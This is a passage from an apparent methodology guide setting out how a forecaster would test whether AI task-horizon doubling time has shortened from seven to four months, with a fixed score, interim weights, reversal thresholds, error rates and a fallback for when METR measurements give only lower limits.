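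4. **Choose the score.** The score is the squared gap, in doublings, between predicted and measured growth. The forecaster scores it once, at twelve months, and doesn't switch to an earlier date if early results look good.

5. **Set the weights for the meantime.** Suppose the forecaster gives the four-month rule 60%, with written reasons. The published forecast is then 5.6-fold growth. If measured growth has a standard error of 0.6 doublings, an 80% interval runs from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold.

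6. **State what would reverse the change.** With that standard error, growth below 3.6-fold would cut the four-month rule's probability from 60% to under 20%, and the forecaster would go back to seven months. Growth above 6.2-fold would raise it to over 80%, and the forecaster would drop the old rule. Anything in between changes the weights and leads to another year of testing. Growth below 1.4-fold or above 18-fold would count against both rules.

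If the seven-month rule is right, this plan has a 6% chance of wrongly adopting the four-month rule and a 59% chance of correctly returning to the seven-month rule. If the four-month rule is right, the plan has a 3% chance of wrongly dropping that rule and a 73% chance of correctly adopting it. The forecaster should recalculate these figures and the thresholds if the real standard error turns out to be larger than assumed, which is quite possible because the starting horizons are noisy as well as the final ones.

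The test could also fail if the models become too good for it to measure. Kinniment and colleagues note in the full title of their update that AI abilities "are getting harder to measure", and eightfold growth from a 40-hour horizon would mean tasks of about two working months. The plan should therefore state what happens if METR can give only a lower limit for some models. If the lower limits alone imply growth above 6.2-fold, the result counts in favour of the four-month rule. Otherwise the forecaster should keep the current weights and find a harder test before claiming that the change was an improvement.
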